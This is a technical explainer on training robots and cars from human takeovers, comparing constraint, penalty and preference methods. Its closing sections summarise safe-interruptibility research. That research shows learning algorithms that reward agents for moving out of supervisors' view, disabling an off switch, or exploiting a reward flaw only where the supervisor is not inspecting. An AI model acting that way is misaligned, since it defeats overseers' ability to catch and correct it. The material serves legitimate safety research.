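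- Q(s, a) ≤ B for steps that the person let pass;
- Q(s, a) > B for the agent's steps shortly before a takeover;
- Q(s, human's action) < Q(s, any other action) for steps the person drove.

The researchers set the threshold, B, to 0. They call the score Q, but it isn't a sum of future rewards, and training doesn't use backups. The team's earlier paper, *Learning from Interventions*, makes explicit that the person has to take over as soon as the car stops being "good enough".

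A log will rarely allow all the inequalities to hold at once, so training minimizes the amount by which the scores violate them:

- max(0, Q(s, a) − B) for accepted steps;
- max(0, B − Q(s, a)) for bad steps;
- max(0, Q(s, human's action) − Q(s, other action)), summed over all other actions, for human-controlled steps.

Suppose step 20, where the car was driving well, has a score of 0.3, and step 45, where it was drifting, has a score of −0.4. Both scores have the wrong sign, so they add 0.3 and 0.4 to the loss. If training lowers the score at step 20 to −0.1, that step adds zero loss, and lowering its score further doesn't reduce the loss any more.

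As written, these losses are all zero when every action scores exactly B, so they can be minimized without distinguishing between actions. An engineer can prevent this by requiring a margin, so that accepted steps must score clearly below B, bad steps clearly above it, and the human's action clearly below the alternatives.

Spencer and colleagues tested the boundary method on a real one-tenth-scale car that had to take a sharp right turn. They marked the last 15 steps before each takeover as bad, because the car planned 15 steps ahead and this was longer than the person's reaction time. The car learned to avoid collisions after 311 human-controlled steps. HG-DAgger, which only copies the person, needed 223, but its car weaved, and its steering was 61% jerkier on the researchers' measure. They attributed this to a training set of mostly abrupt recoveries, with no examples of the smooth driving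 that the person hadn't interrupted.

*Mo' States Mo' Problems* (Ainsworth, Barnes and Srinivasa, 2019) constrains the states an agent may visit instead of the actions it may take. The agent earns a task reward, but if it leaves the set of allowed states, an emergency stop ends the episode and it earns nothing more. The set can come from a supervisor with a stop button, or from recordings of the states an expert visits, even if the recordings don't include the expert's actions.

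The main benefit is faster learning, because the agent doesn't explore states it will never need. In a small grid world, stops in half of the states made learning much faster and barely affected the final result. In a simulated running task, many agents without stops got stuck with poor solutions, such as flipping onto their backs and scooting along. Agents with stops learned to run faster.

A policy trained with emergency stops can also run without them. The stop only takes reward away, so removing it can't lower the policy's expected total reward as long as rewards are never negative. But this guarantee covers only reward, so the policy may earn a high reward and still be unsafe if the reward formula doesn't reduce the reward for collisions.

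### Limiting the number of takeovers

Neither a blocker nor a boundary says how many takeovers are acceptable. To set a number, an engineer can ask training to solve this problem:

maximize R, subject to N ≤ d

R is the expected task reward per episode, N is the expected number of takeovers per episode, and d is the limit. The standard approach combines the two into a single expression, called the Lagrangian:

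L = R − λ × (N − d)

The Lagrange multiplier λ, which is never negative, sets the weight of the penalty for exceeding the limit. Training adjusts the policy to raise L and adjusts λ to lower L.

The term λ × d stays the same whatever the car does, so maximizing L means maximizing R − λ × N, the task reward minus a penalty of λ for each takeover. A takeover limit is therefore a penalty whose weight, λ, adapts during training.

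To lower L, λ has to rise when there are too many takeovers and fall when there are fewer than the limit:

new λ = max(0, λ + step size × (N − d))

Suppose the limit is 1 takeover per episode, the car causes 3, the step size is 0.1 and the weight is 1.0. The new weight is 1.0 + 0.1 × (3 − 1) = 1.2. If the car then improves to 0.5 takeovers per episode, the weight falls to 1.15. The weight stops changing when the car causes exactly 1 takeover per episode, or when the weight reaches zero because the car stays under the limit without any penalty.

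With this approach, the engineer doesn't have to guess how large the penalty for a takeover should be. "At most one takeover per episode" is also easier to discuss with a safety team than a penalty of 1.2. But the limit offers no protection during training, because the weight rises only after the agent has exceeded the limit. Wagener and colleagues found that methods that limit safety violations, including one with a Lagrange multiplier, caused far more violations during training than their own blocker did. Training can also be unstable, because the policy and the weight keep adjusting to each other.

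### A separate weight for every state

A single multiplier weights the constraint equally in every state. Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, use a separate multiplier for each state. They also limit how far the robot's action may be from the human's, instead of how often takeovers happen.

In their method, SiLRI, one neural network learns the average human action in each state and how much people's actions vary around it. The constraint is:

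squared distance from the average human action ≤ number of action dimensions × standard deviation + 0.1

The standard deviation is averaged over the dimensions. The robot has to stay close to people's actions where they always do the same thing, but has more freedom where their actions vary a lot. Zhao and colleagues found that operators were consistent when picking up an object but inconsistent during precise movements, such as hanging a decorative knot on a hook.

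A second network supplies the multiplier λ(s), which rises in states where the robot exceeds the tolerance and shrinks where it doesn't. The policy minimizes:

loss = [−Q(s, robot's action) + λ(s) × squared distance] ÷ (λ(s) + 1)

When the multiplier λ(s) is 0, the robot follows only the Q-values, which it learns from a task reward. When λ(s) is 3, staying close to the human gets three-quarters of the weight. The multiplier has no upper limit and can grow large enough to make training unstable, so the researchers train its network at 1/100 the learning rate of the other networks.

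The team compared the method with others on eight tasks with two kinds of real robot arm. The method reached 90% success in at most half the time HIL-SERL needed. On the knot task, it reached a stable 100% after 60 minutes, while HG-DAgger fell to 40% as clumsy corrections accumulated in its data.

In one task, closing a trash can, they also replaced the multiplier with a constant 0.5. The robot learned just as fast at first but got worse later, when more imperfect corrections arrived. Without the human term, the robot ended up about as good as with the full method but took about 13 minutes longer, so at least in this task, the constraint mainly saved time.

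### Late, mistaken and contradictory takeovers

A blocker fails completely when the human takes over late, because the machine has already taken the bad action. Saunders and colleagues avoided this problem by slowing down the game and choosing catastrophes that a person could prevent at the last moment, but neither is possible for a car in traffic.

With a boundary, a late takeover leaves bad steps on the accepted side, which is a risk if people step in only after a stall, as Teegavarapu and colleagues observed. Marking more of the earlier steps as bad helps, and Spencer and colleagues report that a poor choice of how many to mark lowers performance only gradually, towards that of HG-DAgger. A takeover limit counts late and timely takeovers equally, but it still relies on backups to locate the mistake. SiLRI has no human actions from the drift at steps 40 to 47, so its network has to estimate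 what a person would have done there.

Mistaken takeovers have different costs. For emergency stops, Ainsworth and colleagues prove that the best policy under the stops scores at most this much below the expert:

number of steps × sum of the expert's chances of visiting each stopped state

If an episode has 100 steps worth up to 1 point each, and the chances add up to 2%, the loss is at most 2 points. Wagener and colleagues give a similar bound for unnecessary blocks.

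Missed dangers can matter more. Saunders and colleagues looked for errors in the 20,000 labeled frames from Road Runner and spent 20 minutes correcting them. After retraining on the corrected labels, the Blocker let through one-twentieth as many deaths as before.

A limit on takeovers works especially badly when drivers also take over for reasons unrelated to the car's driving. Suppose a driver takes over twice per episode for planned turns and stops, and the limit is one. The weight then rises by 0.1 every round, even if the car never makes a mistake. The car can only meet the limit by not reaching the junctions where the driver takes over. An engineer should leave these takeovers out of the count or set the limit above their usual number.

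Contradictory takeovers make the boundary between good and bad actions less clear. Suppose the log marks the same action in the same state as good six times and as bad four times. Without a margin, the score with the lowest loss is B, even if the counts are nine and one. With a margin, that score falls on the majority's side of B. In a simulated racing game, Spencer and colleagues used a supervisor program that often gave very different scores to similar-looking states. The learner improved quickly at first and then stopped improving.

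SiLRI handles disagreement better. Suppose again that people pass the van on the left (−0.5) half the time and on the right (+0.5) the other half, but always brake about equally hard. The average steering value is 0. The standard deviation is 0.5 for steering and perhaps 0.05 for braking, which average to 0.275, so the tolerance is 2 × 0.275 + 0.1 = 0.65. Steering to either side has a squared distance of 0.25 from the average, which is within the tolerance. The constraint permits both sides, so the choice can depend on the Q-values.

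SiLRI has no defense against a person who is consistently wrong, because consistency makes the constraint tight. Zhao and colleagues did test a skilled operator and a less skilled one, who needed 99 and 125 steps to finish the same task. SiLRI's success rate was around 74% with both. HG-DAgger averaged 63% after an hour, with results as low as 40%. The test included only one training run per operator.

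### Which constraints allow standing still

A parked car can satisfy all three kinds of constraint if the person only objects to danger, so something else in the objective has to make it move.

The boundary's main weakness is that it gives the car no reason to prefer driving to parking. The takeover penalty without a task reward that Pronovost and colleagues studied has the same problem. The small car in Spencer and colleagues' experiments chose among 64 preset paths and also learned from the person's driving, which probably kept it moving.

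Ainsworth and colleagues point out that an emergency stop has the same gap. The expert starts every episode in the starting position, so that position is allowed, and an agent can stay there for the whole episode. The task reward gives their agents a reason to leave. They also suggest two stricter sets, which they left for future work. One changes over time, so that the starting position is allowed only at the start. Under the other, the episode ends if the agent visits a state more often than the expert did. Either could wrongly trigger the emergency stop when a car waits at a red light that lasts longer than the expert's did.

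A takeover limit with a task reward is more forgiving than a fixed penalty because the weight on takeovers, λ, falls when the car parks. Suppose driving earns 2 points per episode and causes three takeovers, while parking earns nothing and causes none. Driving scores better only if λ is below 0.67, so the car parks at λ = 1.2. With a limit of one takeover, λ then falls by 0.1 per round. After six rounds it reaches 0.6 and the car drives again. The three takeovers raise λ to 0.8, the car parks for two rounds, and the cycle repeats.

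Over each cycle, the car averages exactly one takeover per episode, but it meets the limit by staying parked two-thirds of the time. The cycle ends once the car learns to drive with one takeover or fewer per episode. With a limit of zero, the car might never get the chance to learn to drive within the limit, because the weight λ can't fall, and once λ passes 0.67 the car parks for good.

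## Using the takeover as a preference between two actions

A preference ranks two actions in the same state but, unlike a constraint, doesn't classify either as acceptable or unacceptable. At step 48 of the running example, the preference ranks the person's action (−0.5, −0.5) above the agent's (0.2, 0.5).

The idea comes from training language models, where people compare two answers to the same question. Each step the person drives during a takeover gives a pair of actions, the person's and the one the agent would have taken, as long as the software keeps logging the agent's choice. The running example gives twelve pairs. An engineer can use them to change the policy's probabilities directly, or to set Q-values that the policy then learns from.

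### Changing the policy's probabilities

Cai and colleagues take the direct route, with a loss that other researchers developed for machine translation:

loss = −log σ(β × [log π(human's action | state) − log π(agent's action | state)])

Here σ is the sigmoid function, which converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a positive number that the engineer chooses. For continuous actions such as steering, π is a probability density, which can be greater than 1.

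Suppose the policy gives the human's action a density of 0.1 and its own a density of 2. The difference in logarithms is log(0.1 ÷ 2), or about −3. The loss is 3.04 with β = 1 and 0.85 with β = 0.1. The table also covers the case where training has swapped the two densities. "Push" is how fast the loss falls as the difference in logarithms rises.

| | β = 1 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss when the agent's action is 20 times as probable | 3.04 | 0.85 |
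| Loss when the human's action is 20 times as probable | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| Push in the first case | 0.95 | 0.057 |
| Push in the second case | 0.048 | 0.043 |

With β = 1, training makes large updates until the two actions are in the right order, then nearly stops. Cai and colleagues use β = 0.1, which makes the updates smaller but keeps them almost the same size even after the order is right.

The loss depends only on the ratio of the two densities, so a policy can achieve a low loss while making both actions improbable. Densities of 0.001 and 0.00005 give the same loss as 2 and 0.1, and the rest of the probability can go to actions that nobody has judged.

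A policy that outputs a single bell curve has a different problem, because the loss rewards it for overshooting the human's action. For a curve with a standard deviation of 0.5 and β = 0.1, the loss is 0.56 when the center is exactly on the human's action. The loss falls to 0.42 when the center moves past that action to (−1, −1), which is full left with full braking, because the rejected action is then even further away.

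Adding a label term to the loss fixes this. Copying the person exactly then gives a total loss of about 1.01, while overshooting gives 1.88. Cai and colleagues add such a term, with equal weight, to keep the policy close to what the person demonstrated.

### Copying a pair to states the car never reached

Their full method is Predictive Preference Learning (PPL). It also stores pairs for states that the car would have reached if the person had not taken over:

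1. Every ten steps, or once a second, the software predicts where the car would go if it kept repeating its proposed action. It draws this path on the person's screen.
2. The person takes over if the path looks unsafe or isn't what they want.
3. At each step the person drives, the software predicts the next few states that the agent's action would have led to. It stores the same pair of actions for the current state and for each predicted state.

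The forecast lets people step in before the car is in danger. The log then lacks the dangerous states that the agent would have entered by itself, so the predicted states are used in their place.

The number of predicted states is the preference horizon, L. With L = 4, the twelve human-controlled steps of the running example yield 60 pairs instead of 12. The pair from step 48 also applies to the positions the car would have reached 0.1 to 0.4 seconds later, closer to the van. Using the human's action in those positions is a guess, since the person chose it for step 48. Braking at half strength is probably still right 0.4 seconds later, but a full second later the car might need to brake much harder.

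Cai and colleagues prove a bound that describes this trade-off:

person's score − agent's score ≤ U ÷ (1 − γ) × (√A + 2 × δ_dist)

A = [ε + 4 × (βM + log 2) × δ_pref] ÷ 2β + βM² ÷ 8

The symbols mean the following:

- δ_dist measures how much the states in the stored pairs differ from the states the agent visits when it is alone.
- δ_pref measures how much the stored pairs differ from the ones an engineer would get by sampling both actions in the predicted state itself.
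- ε is how much higher the preference loss is for the agent's policy than for the person's.
- U is the most that the choice of action can change the Q-value in any state, if the person drives afterwards.
- M is the most that the log-probabilities of two actions can differ.

A longer horizon should lower δ_dist, because the pairs cover more of the places the agent would go. It raises δ_pref, because the copied action fits less and less well. The theorem doesn't determine which horizon is best, and the bound is too loose to predict performance. Even if the pairs and the training are perfect, so that ε and both δ terms are 0, the bound allows the agent to score 34 points below the person when U = 1, γ = 0.99, β = 0.1 and M = 3. The largest possible gap is 100 points.

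In the driving simulator, the success rate rose as the horizon L grew from 2 to 4, then fell at longer horizons. The researchers chose a horizon of 6 for a robot arm that had to fit a ring over a peg. An engineer would therefore have to tune L for each machine.

### What each part of PPL contributes

To find out which parts matter, Cai and colleagues removed or changed them one at a time. The supervisor was a trained driving program that succeeds in 83% of episodes when it drives alone. The table gives the learner's success rate without supervision after 10,000 training steps.

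| Version | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Full method | 81% |
| A different preference loss (DPO) | 80% |
| Predictions from a simple physics formula instead of the simulator | 78% |
| Random action in place of the supervisor's | 45% |
| Label term only | 42% |
| Random action in place of the agent's | 38% |
| Copying the supervisor's action in the predicted states, with no comparison | 36% |
| Preference term only | 4% |

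The preference term is nearly useless on its own. When it was used alone, the supervisor also had to drive 58% of the training steps, compared with 18% for the full method. This fits the weakness described above, since only the label term ties the policy to demonstrated actions.

The agent's rejected action carries information. Replacing it with a random action cut the success rate by more than half, as did leaving it out and copying only the supervisor's action. Training on extra predicted states without comparing the two actions worked slightly worse than training on plain labels for real states.

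The preference term can double the success rate even though it is weak. For the bell-curve policy in the example, with β = 0.1, it pulls the center towards the human's action at step 48 only about a seventeenth as hard as the label term does. Most of its benefit may come from the predicted states, which have no labels.

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) is the best-known loss of this kind. It measures each action's probability relative to a reference policy, which in this comparison first had to learn from 10,000 steps of demonstrations. Cai and colleagues' loss performed as well without a reference policy.

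The physics formula matters for real cars because they can't run a perfect simulator of the street ahead. It predicts only the car's own motion and assumes that all other traffic stands still. In the driving task, PPL still beat the methods it was compared with when the predicted states had random errors of up to 25%.

With real people supervising through a gamepad, the trained car succeeded in 76% of test episodes after 12 minutes of training, compared with 95% for the person. The five participants were students with driving licenses and gaming experience, and all the experiments took place in simulation. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the person always knows and demonstrates the best correction. The label term needs this assumption, although the preference pair needs only a weaker one.

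### Setting two Q-values instead

Proxy Value Propagation (PVP), the method of Peng and colleagues, uses the same pair to train Q-values. At each human-controlled step, it adds this loss:

loss = (Q(s, human's action) − 1)² + (Q(s, agent's action) + 1)²

If the network estimates a Q-value of 0.2 for the human's action and 0.6 for the agent's, the loss is 0.64 + 2.56 = 3.2. Training moves the two estimates towards +1 and −1, and the policy learns to choose actions with high Q-values.

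A reward of −1 for the agent's action would need a next state, which the log doesn't have. A value label needs only a state and an action because it sets the target for the Q-value directly.

PVP also applies backups to every logged step, with all rewards at 0:

Q(s, a) ← γ × Q(s′, a′)

These spread the labels to the 88 steps that the agent drove. They seem essential, as the success rate in the driving simulator was 22% without them and 86% with them, although the 22% comes from a single run.

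The squares in the loss also matter because they hold the two Q-values near +1 and −1. When Peng and colleagues tried an objective that only widens the gap between the Q-values, the values grew much larger, the policy quickly picked up the person's most extreme actions, and success in another driving simulator fell from 73% to 27%. The direct loss has a similar weakness because it also depends only on a difference.

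In *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025) moved PVP from simulation to physical robots. They added a label term to the policy's objective and trained a four-legged robot and a wheeled delivery robot from scratch. Each training session had 2,000 steps, or about seven minutes of supervision, and took less than 15 minutes in total.

In one task, the delivery robot had to travel down a corridor using color and depth images. In 20 trials for each test, the researchers compared it with a robot trained to imitate about 2,000 steps of human demonstrations.

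| Test | PVP with a label term | Copying demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Drive down an empty corridor | 100% | 25% |
| Avoid fixed obstacles | 85% | 50% |
| Avoid a walking person | 90% | 45% |
| Stop for a person, then continue | 100% | 60% |

These results also show that PVP didn't teach this robot to stand still, because a robot that got stuck where it should have kept moving failed the trial. In the second task, following a person, the four-legged robot handled a sharp turn in all 20 trials, although nobody had demonstrated it, while the copying robot always failed. The experiment doesn't show how much the value labels contributed, because the only comparison on real robots was with a method that used no takeovers.

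### Letting the robot outgrow the person

Neither method has a way to decide that the agent's action has become better than the person's. Mo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OHP-RL*, add one for a Franka robot arm, which also receives a reward of 1 for finishing its task. The arm learns Q-values only from actions that it or the operator actually carried out. The rejected action affects the policy alone, through this loss:

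loss = gate × (distance to the human's action − distance to the rejected action)

The loss measures both distances from the action the policy currently chooses. At step 48 of the running example, the loss is 1.22 times the gate if the policy chooses the rejected action and −1.22 times the gate if it chooses the human's action. Overshooting to (−1, −1) gives −1.21 times the gate, which is almost the same as for the human's action, so the task reward has to distinguish between the two.

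The gate is a number between 0 and 1 that a separate network learns for each state. In states where someone intervened, its target is:

gate target = σ(Q-value of the human's action − Q-value of the policy's current action)

If the Q-values are 0.6 for the correction and 0.4 for the policy's action, the target is 0.55. When the policy has found a better action than the correction, the target drops below 0.5 and the preference loses influence. It keeps some influence because, with a single reward of 1, Q-values mostly lie between 0 and 1, so the target stays between about 0.27 and 0.73. In states without an intervention, training pulls the gate towards 0.

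The arm succeeded in 100% of trials at pressing a bell, 70% at pushing a ball and 68% at moving a sandbag. For PVP, the success rates were 100%, 32% and 34%, but Mo and colleagues had heavily modified it, with a value label of 0.1 on only the first step of each takeover, so this comparison doesn't test the original method.

On the bell task, fixing the gate at 0.5 everywhere lowered the success rate to 76%. Removing the task reward and keeping only the preference term lowered it to 34%, which agrees with PPL's result that a preference term is not enough on its own.

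The most useful experiment for an engineer with unskilled supervisors used the sandbag. Operators normally guided the arm back to a good path, but in one version they only moved it away from danger. With these coarser corrections, the success rate of OHP-RL, the preference method, fell from 68% to 52%. The success rate of SiLRI, the constraint method that keeps the robot close to the human's average action, fell from 66% to 30%.

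### Pairs without people, and labels without pairs

Other researchers have changed what goes into the pair. *TakeAD* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned a simulated car that drives from camera images. The supervisor was a rule-based planner that had complete data on the traffic. It took over for two seconds whenever it predicted a collision or its steering differed from the car's by more than 0.2.

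The policy chooses from fixed lists of options, including 4,096 possible paths. The planner's choice is the better action, and the worse action is the option to which the model currently assigns the highest probability. If another wrong option becomes more probable than the original mistake during training, it becomes the new worse action. When the planner's choice is the most probable option, the loss is zero.

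The original car successfully completed 25.4% of the 220 routes in a benchmark. Copying the planner raised this to 29.8%, preference training alone to 33.2%, and copying followed by preference training to 34.9%. The last two differ by only about four routes. Repeating the process with new takeovers raised the rate to 40.8%. Liu and colleagues explain that copying makes the right actions more likely but doesn't suppress the wrong ones.

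The car also tended to stay still after stopping, which the team describes as a common problem with imitation. Even with preference training, they still needed a rule that applies the throttle for a second if the car has stood still for 2.5 seconds with no vehicle ahead.

In *Robotic Policy Learning via Human-assisted Action Preference Optimization*, Xia, Yang and colleagues (2025) train robot arms by labeling single actions instead of comparing pairs. They argue that meaningful pairs are hard to collect because a robot can't go back and try a second action in the same situation. Their method labels the robot's last ten actions before a takeover as undesirable and all other actions, including the person's corrections, as desirable.

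Training compares each action's probability with what it was at the start of the round:

r = log(current probability ÷ probability at the start of the round)

loss for a desirable action = −λ × σ(r − z)

loss for an undesirable action = −λ × σ(z − r)

Here z measures how far the policy as a whole has moved, and λ is a weight. If λ is 1 and z is 0.1, halving the probability of an undesirable action lowers its loss from −0.52 to −0.69. The weight is larger for an undesirable action close to what the policy would still do, and for a desirable action the policy still gets wrong.

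On four simulated tasks, the average success rate was 48%, compared with 40.5% before this training and 39% with labels. In a real insertion task, it was 85% against 65%, a difference of only four successes in 20 trials. A method with pairs did worst in simulation, at 37%. That isn't strong evidence against pairs from takeovers, because Xia and colleagues made the worse actions by adding random noise to the robot's predictions instead of using the actions that people had overridden.

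*Improving While Deployed* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) offers better evidence, from 11,162 takeovers of real cars in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai. The model plans a path for the next six seconds and replans ten times a second, so the car drives only the start of each plan. The researchers argue that this makes comparisons with the model's plans unreliable. Instead, they treat the path the car actually took as a negative example if it includes a takeover.

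They then look for something better to copy:

1. They create candidate paths by varying the model's own plans and by moving the person's correction 0.5 to 2.5 seconds earlier.
2. They train a network to score the paths, using normal driving as positive examples and the paths with takeovers as negative ones.
3. In the six seconds before each takeover, they replace the recorded path with the best candidate if its score is clearly higher.
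4. They train the driving model to copy the result.

In the running example, moving the correction back 0.5 seconds would start it at step 43, and moving it back 1 second would start it at step 38. The mistake happened at step 40, so one of these candidates should be close to what the car ought to have done.

In scenes reconstructed from other real takeovers, the updated model succeeded 81.6% of the time, compared with 70.9% for the original and 75.3% for a model that copied the recorded driving. The surrounding traffic replayed its logged movements, so it couldn't react to the car.

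The researchers also trained the scoring network with pairs. That model succeeded in 76.3% of cases, compared with 81.4% for their own version on the same cases. Without a preference signal, the model reached 77.2%. But the pairs treated the recorded path as the better one even when it began before the takeover and so included the model's own mistake. The comparison shows that this is a bad way to build pairs, but it doesn't test pairs taken once the person is already driving.

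The methods differ most in what they count as the worse action, and in whether anyone saw its result.

| Method | Marked better | Marked worse | Did the machine carry out the worse action? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPL | Human's action, also in predicted states | Agent's proposal at the same step | No |
| PVP | Human's action (Q-value of +1) | Agent's proposal at the same step (Q-value of −1) | No |
| OHP-RL | Human's action | Agent's proposal at the same step | No |
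| TakeAD | Planner's action | The model's current favorite | No |
| Action Preference Optimization | Corrections, demonstrations and most robot actions | Last ten robot actions before a takeover | Yes |
| *Improving While Deployed* | Normal driving and driving after a takeover | Recorded path that includes a takeover | Yes, until the person took over |

### How far to trust the rejected action

A pair assumes that the person would have chosen their own action over the agent's, though usually nobody asked them. The person who took over at step 48 was reacting to the drift and couldn't see that the agent was about to command (0.2, 0.5). From step 49 to step 59 they were driving, yet the log still marks eleven more proposals as worse. PPL's forecast reduces this problem by showing people where a proposal leads, but only once every ten steps.

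The proposal may already have been a recovery, such as the (−0.4, −0.3) from earlier, in which case the pair labels a sensible action as worse. With the direct loss and a bell-curve policy, this does little harm, because the two actions are so close together that the push on the center of the curve is about six times weaker than for the original proposal.

PVP has no such protection, because its labels are always +1 and −1. When the two actions are nearly identical, the network still has to learn values that differ by 2. It will probably either rate both near 0 or learn a sharp drop that makes the policy unstable. An engineer could leave out pairs of very similar actions or bring their labels closer together.

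The corrections that Teegavarapu and colleagues scored suggest that some pairs label the worse action as better. Every method here that uses pairs marks the human's or supervisor's action as better, so collecting more data from the same person doesn't correct a mistake that person makes consistently. OHP-RL's gate can reduce the effect of such a pair, but only once its Q-values are accurate.

A correct pair can also be unhelpful, because it compares the human's action with only one alternative. Steering gently at step 48 without braking might have been better than either action, but the log has no record of it.

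Supervisors who disagree cause another problem. Suppose that in six takeovers the person steered left around the van (−0.5) when the agent proposed going right (+0.5), and in four they did the opposite. With β = 1, the direct loss is lowest for a bell curve centered at −0.10, which takes the car into the van. With β = 0.1, it is lowest at about −1, so the car goes left. But adding the label term moves the center back to about −0.11, so for this kind of policy, PPL's combined loss has the same weakness as plain labels.

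### Correcting the steps before the takeover

Like the label loss, the direct loss has no term for future takeovers, so it doesn't reward the car for provoking or avoiding them. It also makes no correction at step 40. PPL's predicted states extend the pair forwards, to places the car would have reached after step 48, but not back to the start of the drift. PPL relies on the forecast to make the person step in sooner. Action Preference Optimization marks the ten steps before the takeover, which would include the whole drift.

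OHP-RL's preference loss doesn't account for later consequences either, but its Q-values do. They are trained on the task reward, so an early mistake can still be credited with reward if the operator rescues the attempt.

PVP's backups carry its labels back to the drift, and their effect depends on which action the agent would choose at step 48. If it would still choose (0.2, 0.5), the backups start from −1. With γ = 0.95, step 47 gets −0.95 and the mistake at step 40 gets −0.66, which discourages the drift. Once the agent has learned to choose the person's action at step 48, the backups start from +1 and the mistake gets +0.66. A drive without a takeover has no labels, so its values shrink towards 0. In theory, drifting towards the van then gets a higher value than staying in the lane.

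The same incentive made the +1 reward for human-controlled steps fail, but it is weaker with PVP. The +1 reward adds up over the whole takeover, whereas PVP's label holds the value near 1 however long the person drives. The labels also cover ordinary driving at the end of each takeover, and the network may extend those high values to similar states in which the agent drives well. Peng and colleagues report no provoked takeovers with PVP, and their trained cars drove well alone, but they didn't test for provocation directly.

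## How the update rule decides whether an agent plans around the human

Every Q-value backup, not only PVP's, needs an assumption about the next action, and this assumption affects how the trained agent responds to takeovers. With the same log and rewards, one algorithm can produce a car that drives as if nobody will ever take over, while another can produce one that picks its route to avoid the supervisor.

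*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) illustrates the problem with a warehouse robot. The robot earns 0.6 points for sorting boxes indoors and 1 point for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside when it rains, a person shuts it down and carries it in. If both jobs take equally long, these interruptions reduce the average reward for working outside to 0.5 points, so the robot learns to stay indoors. This is undesirable because carrying in boxes is the more important job.

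Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if interruptions during training don't stop it from learning the behavior that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. Such an agent learns neither to prevent interruptions nor to seek them. They proved that Q-learning, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, has this property. Sarsa, another standard algorithm, lacks it but gains it with a small change to its update rule.

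The proof requires that interruptions are not certain during training. If a person shut the robot down every time it went outside, it would never learn the value of carrying a box. Orseau and Armstrong therefore keep the probability of an interruption below 1 and let it rise towards 1 as training goes on. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extends the idea to several agents that learn at the same time.

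Orseau and Armstrong also assume that the reward function is already correct, so the agent can learn nothing about its task from an interruption. RLIF makes nearly the opposite assumption, because takeovers are its only source of reward.

### When the executed action isn't the chosen one

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, developed a more general theory. Reinforcement learning usually models a task as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving from one state to another. The model assumes that the machine executes whatever action the policy chooses. Their version, the modified-action Markov decision process, drops this assumption and adds a function:

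P_A(a | π, s) = the probability that the machine executes action a in state s when the agent's policy is π

For the car, this function describes the switch between the agent and the person. It can also depend on the whole policy, for example if a supervisor inspects the neural network before letting it act. Langlois and Everitt call the agent's own policy the virtual policy. They call the behavior policy, which is the resulting mixture of agent and supervisor, the empirical policy.

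They compare three backups:

- **Q-learning:** Q(s, a) ← r + γ × (the highest Q-value of any action in s′)
- **Virtual Sarsa:** Q(s, a) ← r + γ × Q(s′, an action drawn from the agent's own policy)
- **Empirical Sarsa:** Q(s, a) ← r + γ × Q(s′, the action the machine executed in s′)

In all three, the action a on the left is the one the machine executed. Virtual Sarsa is essentially Orseau and Armstrong's modified Sarsa, and empirical Sarsa is ordinary Sarsa.

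In the running example, the three rules give step 47 different values. Suppose the Q-values at step 48 are 0.8 for steering gently left, 0.5 for the person's action and 0.1 for the agent's proposal. The discount factor is 0.95, and step 47 has no immediate reward.

| Backup | Assumed action at step 48 | New value at step 47 |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Steering gently left | 0.76 |
| Virtual Sarsa | The agent's proposal, (0.2, 0.5) | 0.095 |
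| Empirical Sarsa | The person's action, (−0.5, −0.5) | 0.475 |

Virtual Sarsa starts out far from Q-learning but becomes more like it as its policy learns to choose the best action. Both rules estimate values for a car that will carry out its own choices from step 48 on. Langlois and Everitt prove that both end up with the policy that would be best without overrides, provided the agent keeps trying every action in every state during training. Empirical Sarsa instead estimates values for the agent and person acting together, and in some environments its equations have no solution.

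An algorithm that directly maximizes total reward doesn't need to assume anything about the next action. An evolution strategy, for example, tries many variations of a policy, adds up the reward each one earns, and moves the policy towards the best ones. If a person overrides some actions during these trials, the search favors policies that earn high reward with those overrides included.

### Two ways to avoid an override

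Langlois and Everitt describe two incentives that an algorithm can create:

- An **adversarial state incentive** rewards the agent for moving to states with less oversight, for example by hiding from the supervisor or disabling an off switch.
- An **adversarial policy incentive** rewards the agent for shaping its present action, or the policy itself, so that the supervisor doesn't modify it. A network might learn to look harmless under inspection.

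Q-learning and virtual Sarsa create neither incentive. Empirical Sarsa creates only the state incentive, because its Q-values include the effect of later overrides, but it chooses the present action as if it were certain to be carried out. Direct maximization creates both incentives.

They tested this in a tiny environment with a flawed reward. The agent first chooses whether to do a task in simulation or for real. Either way, it can complete the task honestly or exploit the flaw for one extra point. Before the agent acts for real, a supervisor runs its policy in the simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task, and the agent gets −3 points.

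| Algorithm | First choice | In simulation | In the real task | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and virtual Sarsa | Real task | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −3 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit | 1 |
| Evolution strategy | Real task | Completes honestly | Exploits | 3 |

The environment reversed the agent's first choice 10% of the time, and the points are for episodes in which that choice stood. Doing the real task honestly would have earned 2 points. Each algorithm reached the same policy in all 100 of its training runs.

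Because of the state incentive, empirical Sarsa moved to where nobody was checking. The evolution strategy learned to behave well only where the supervisor inspected. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa scored low, but Langlois and Everitt consider them arguably the most desirable of the four algorithms because the supervisor constantly catches them and so finds out that the reward is flawed.

### The off switch and the whisky

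Two older test worlds from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) show that ignoring overrides isn't always good. In both, an agent walks across a small grid to a goal worth 50 points and loses 1 point per step.

In the off-switch world, the path leads through a cell where the agent has a 50% chance of being interrupted. An interrupted agent stays there until the episode ends after 100 steps, which gives it a total of −100. The agent can disable the interruption by taking a longer path over a button, but the designers want it not to press the button.

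In the whisky world, a flask on the direct path gives the agent 5 extra points. After drinking it, the agent acts randomly most of the time and takes much longer to reach the goal. Here the designers want the agent to walk around the flask.

Leike and colleagues found that Rainbow, an agent that builds on Q-learning, ignored the button but drank the whisky. When they gave Rainbow a Sarsa update, it avoided the whisky. Langlois and Everitt then ran all four of their algorithms on slightly modified versions of both worlds.

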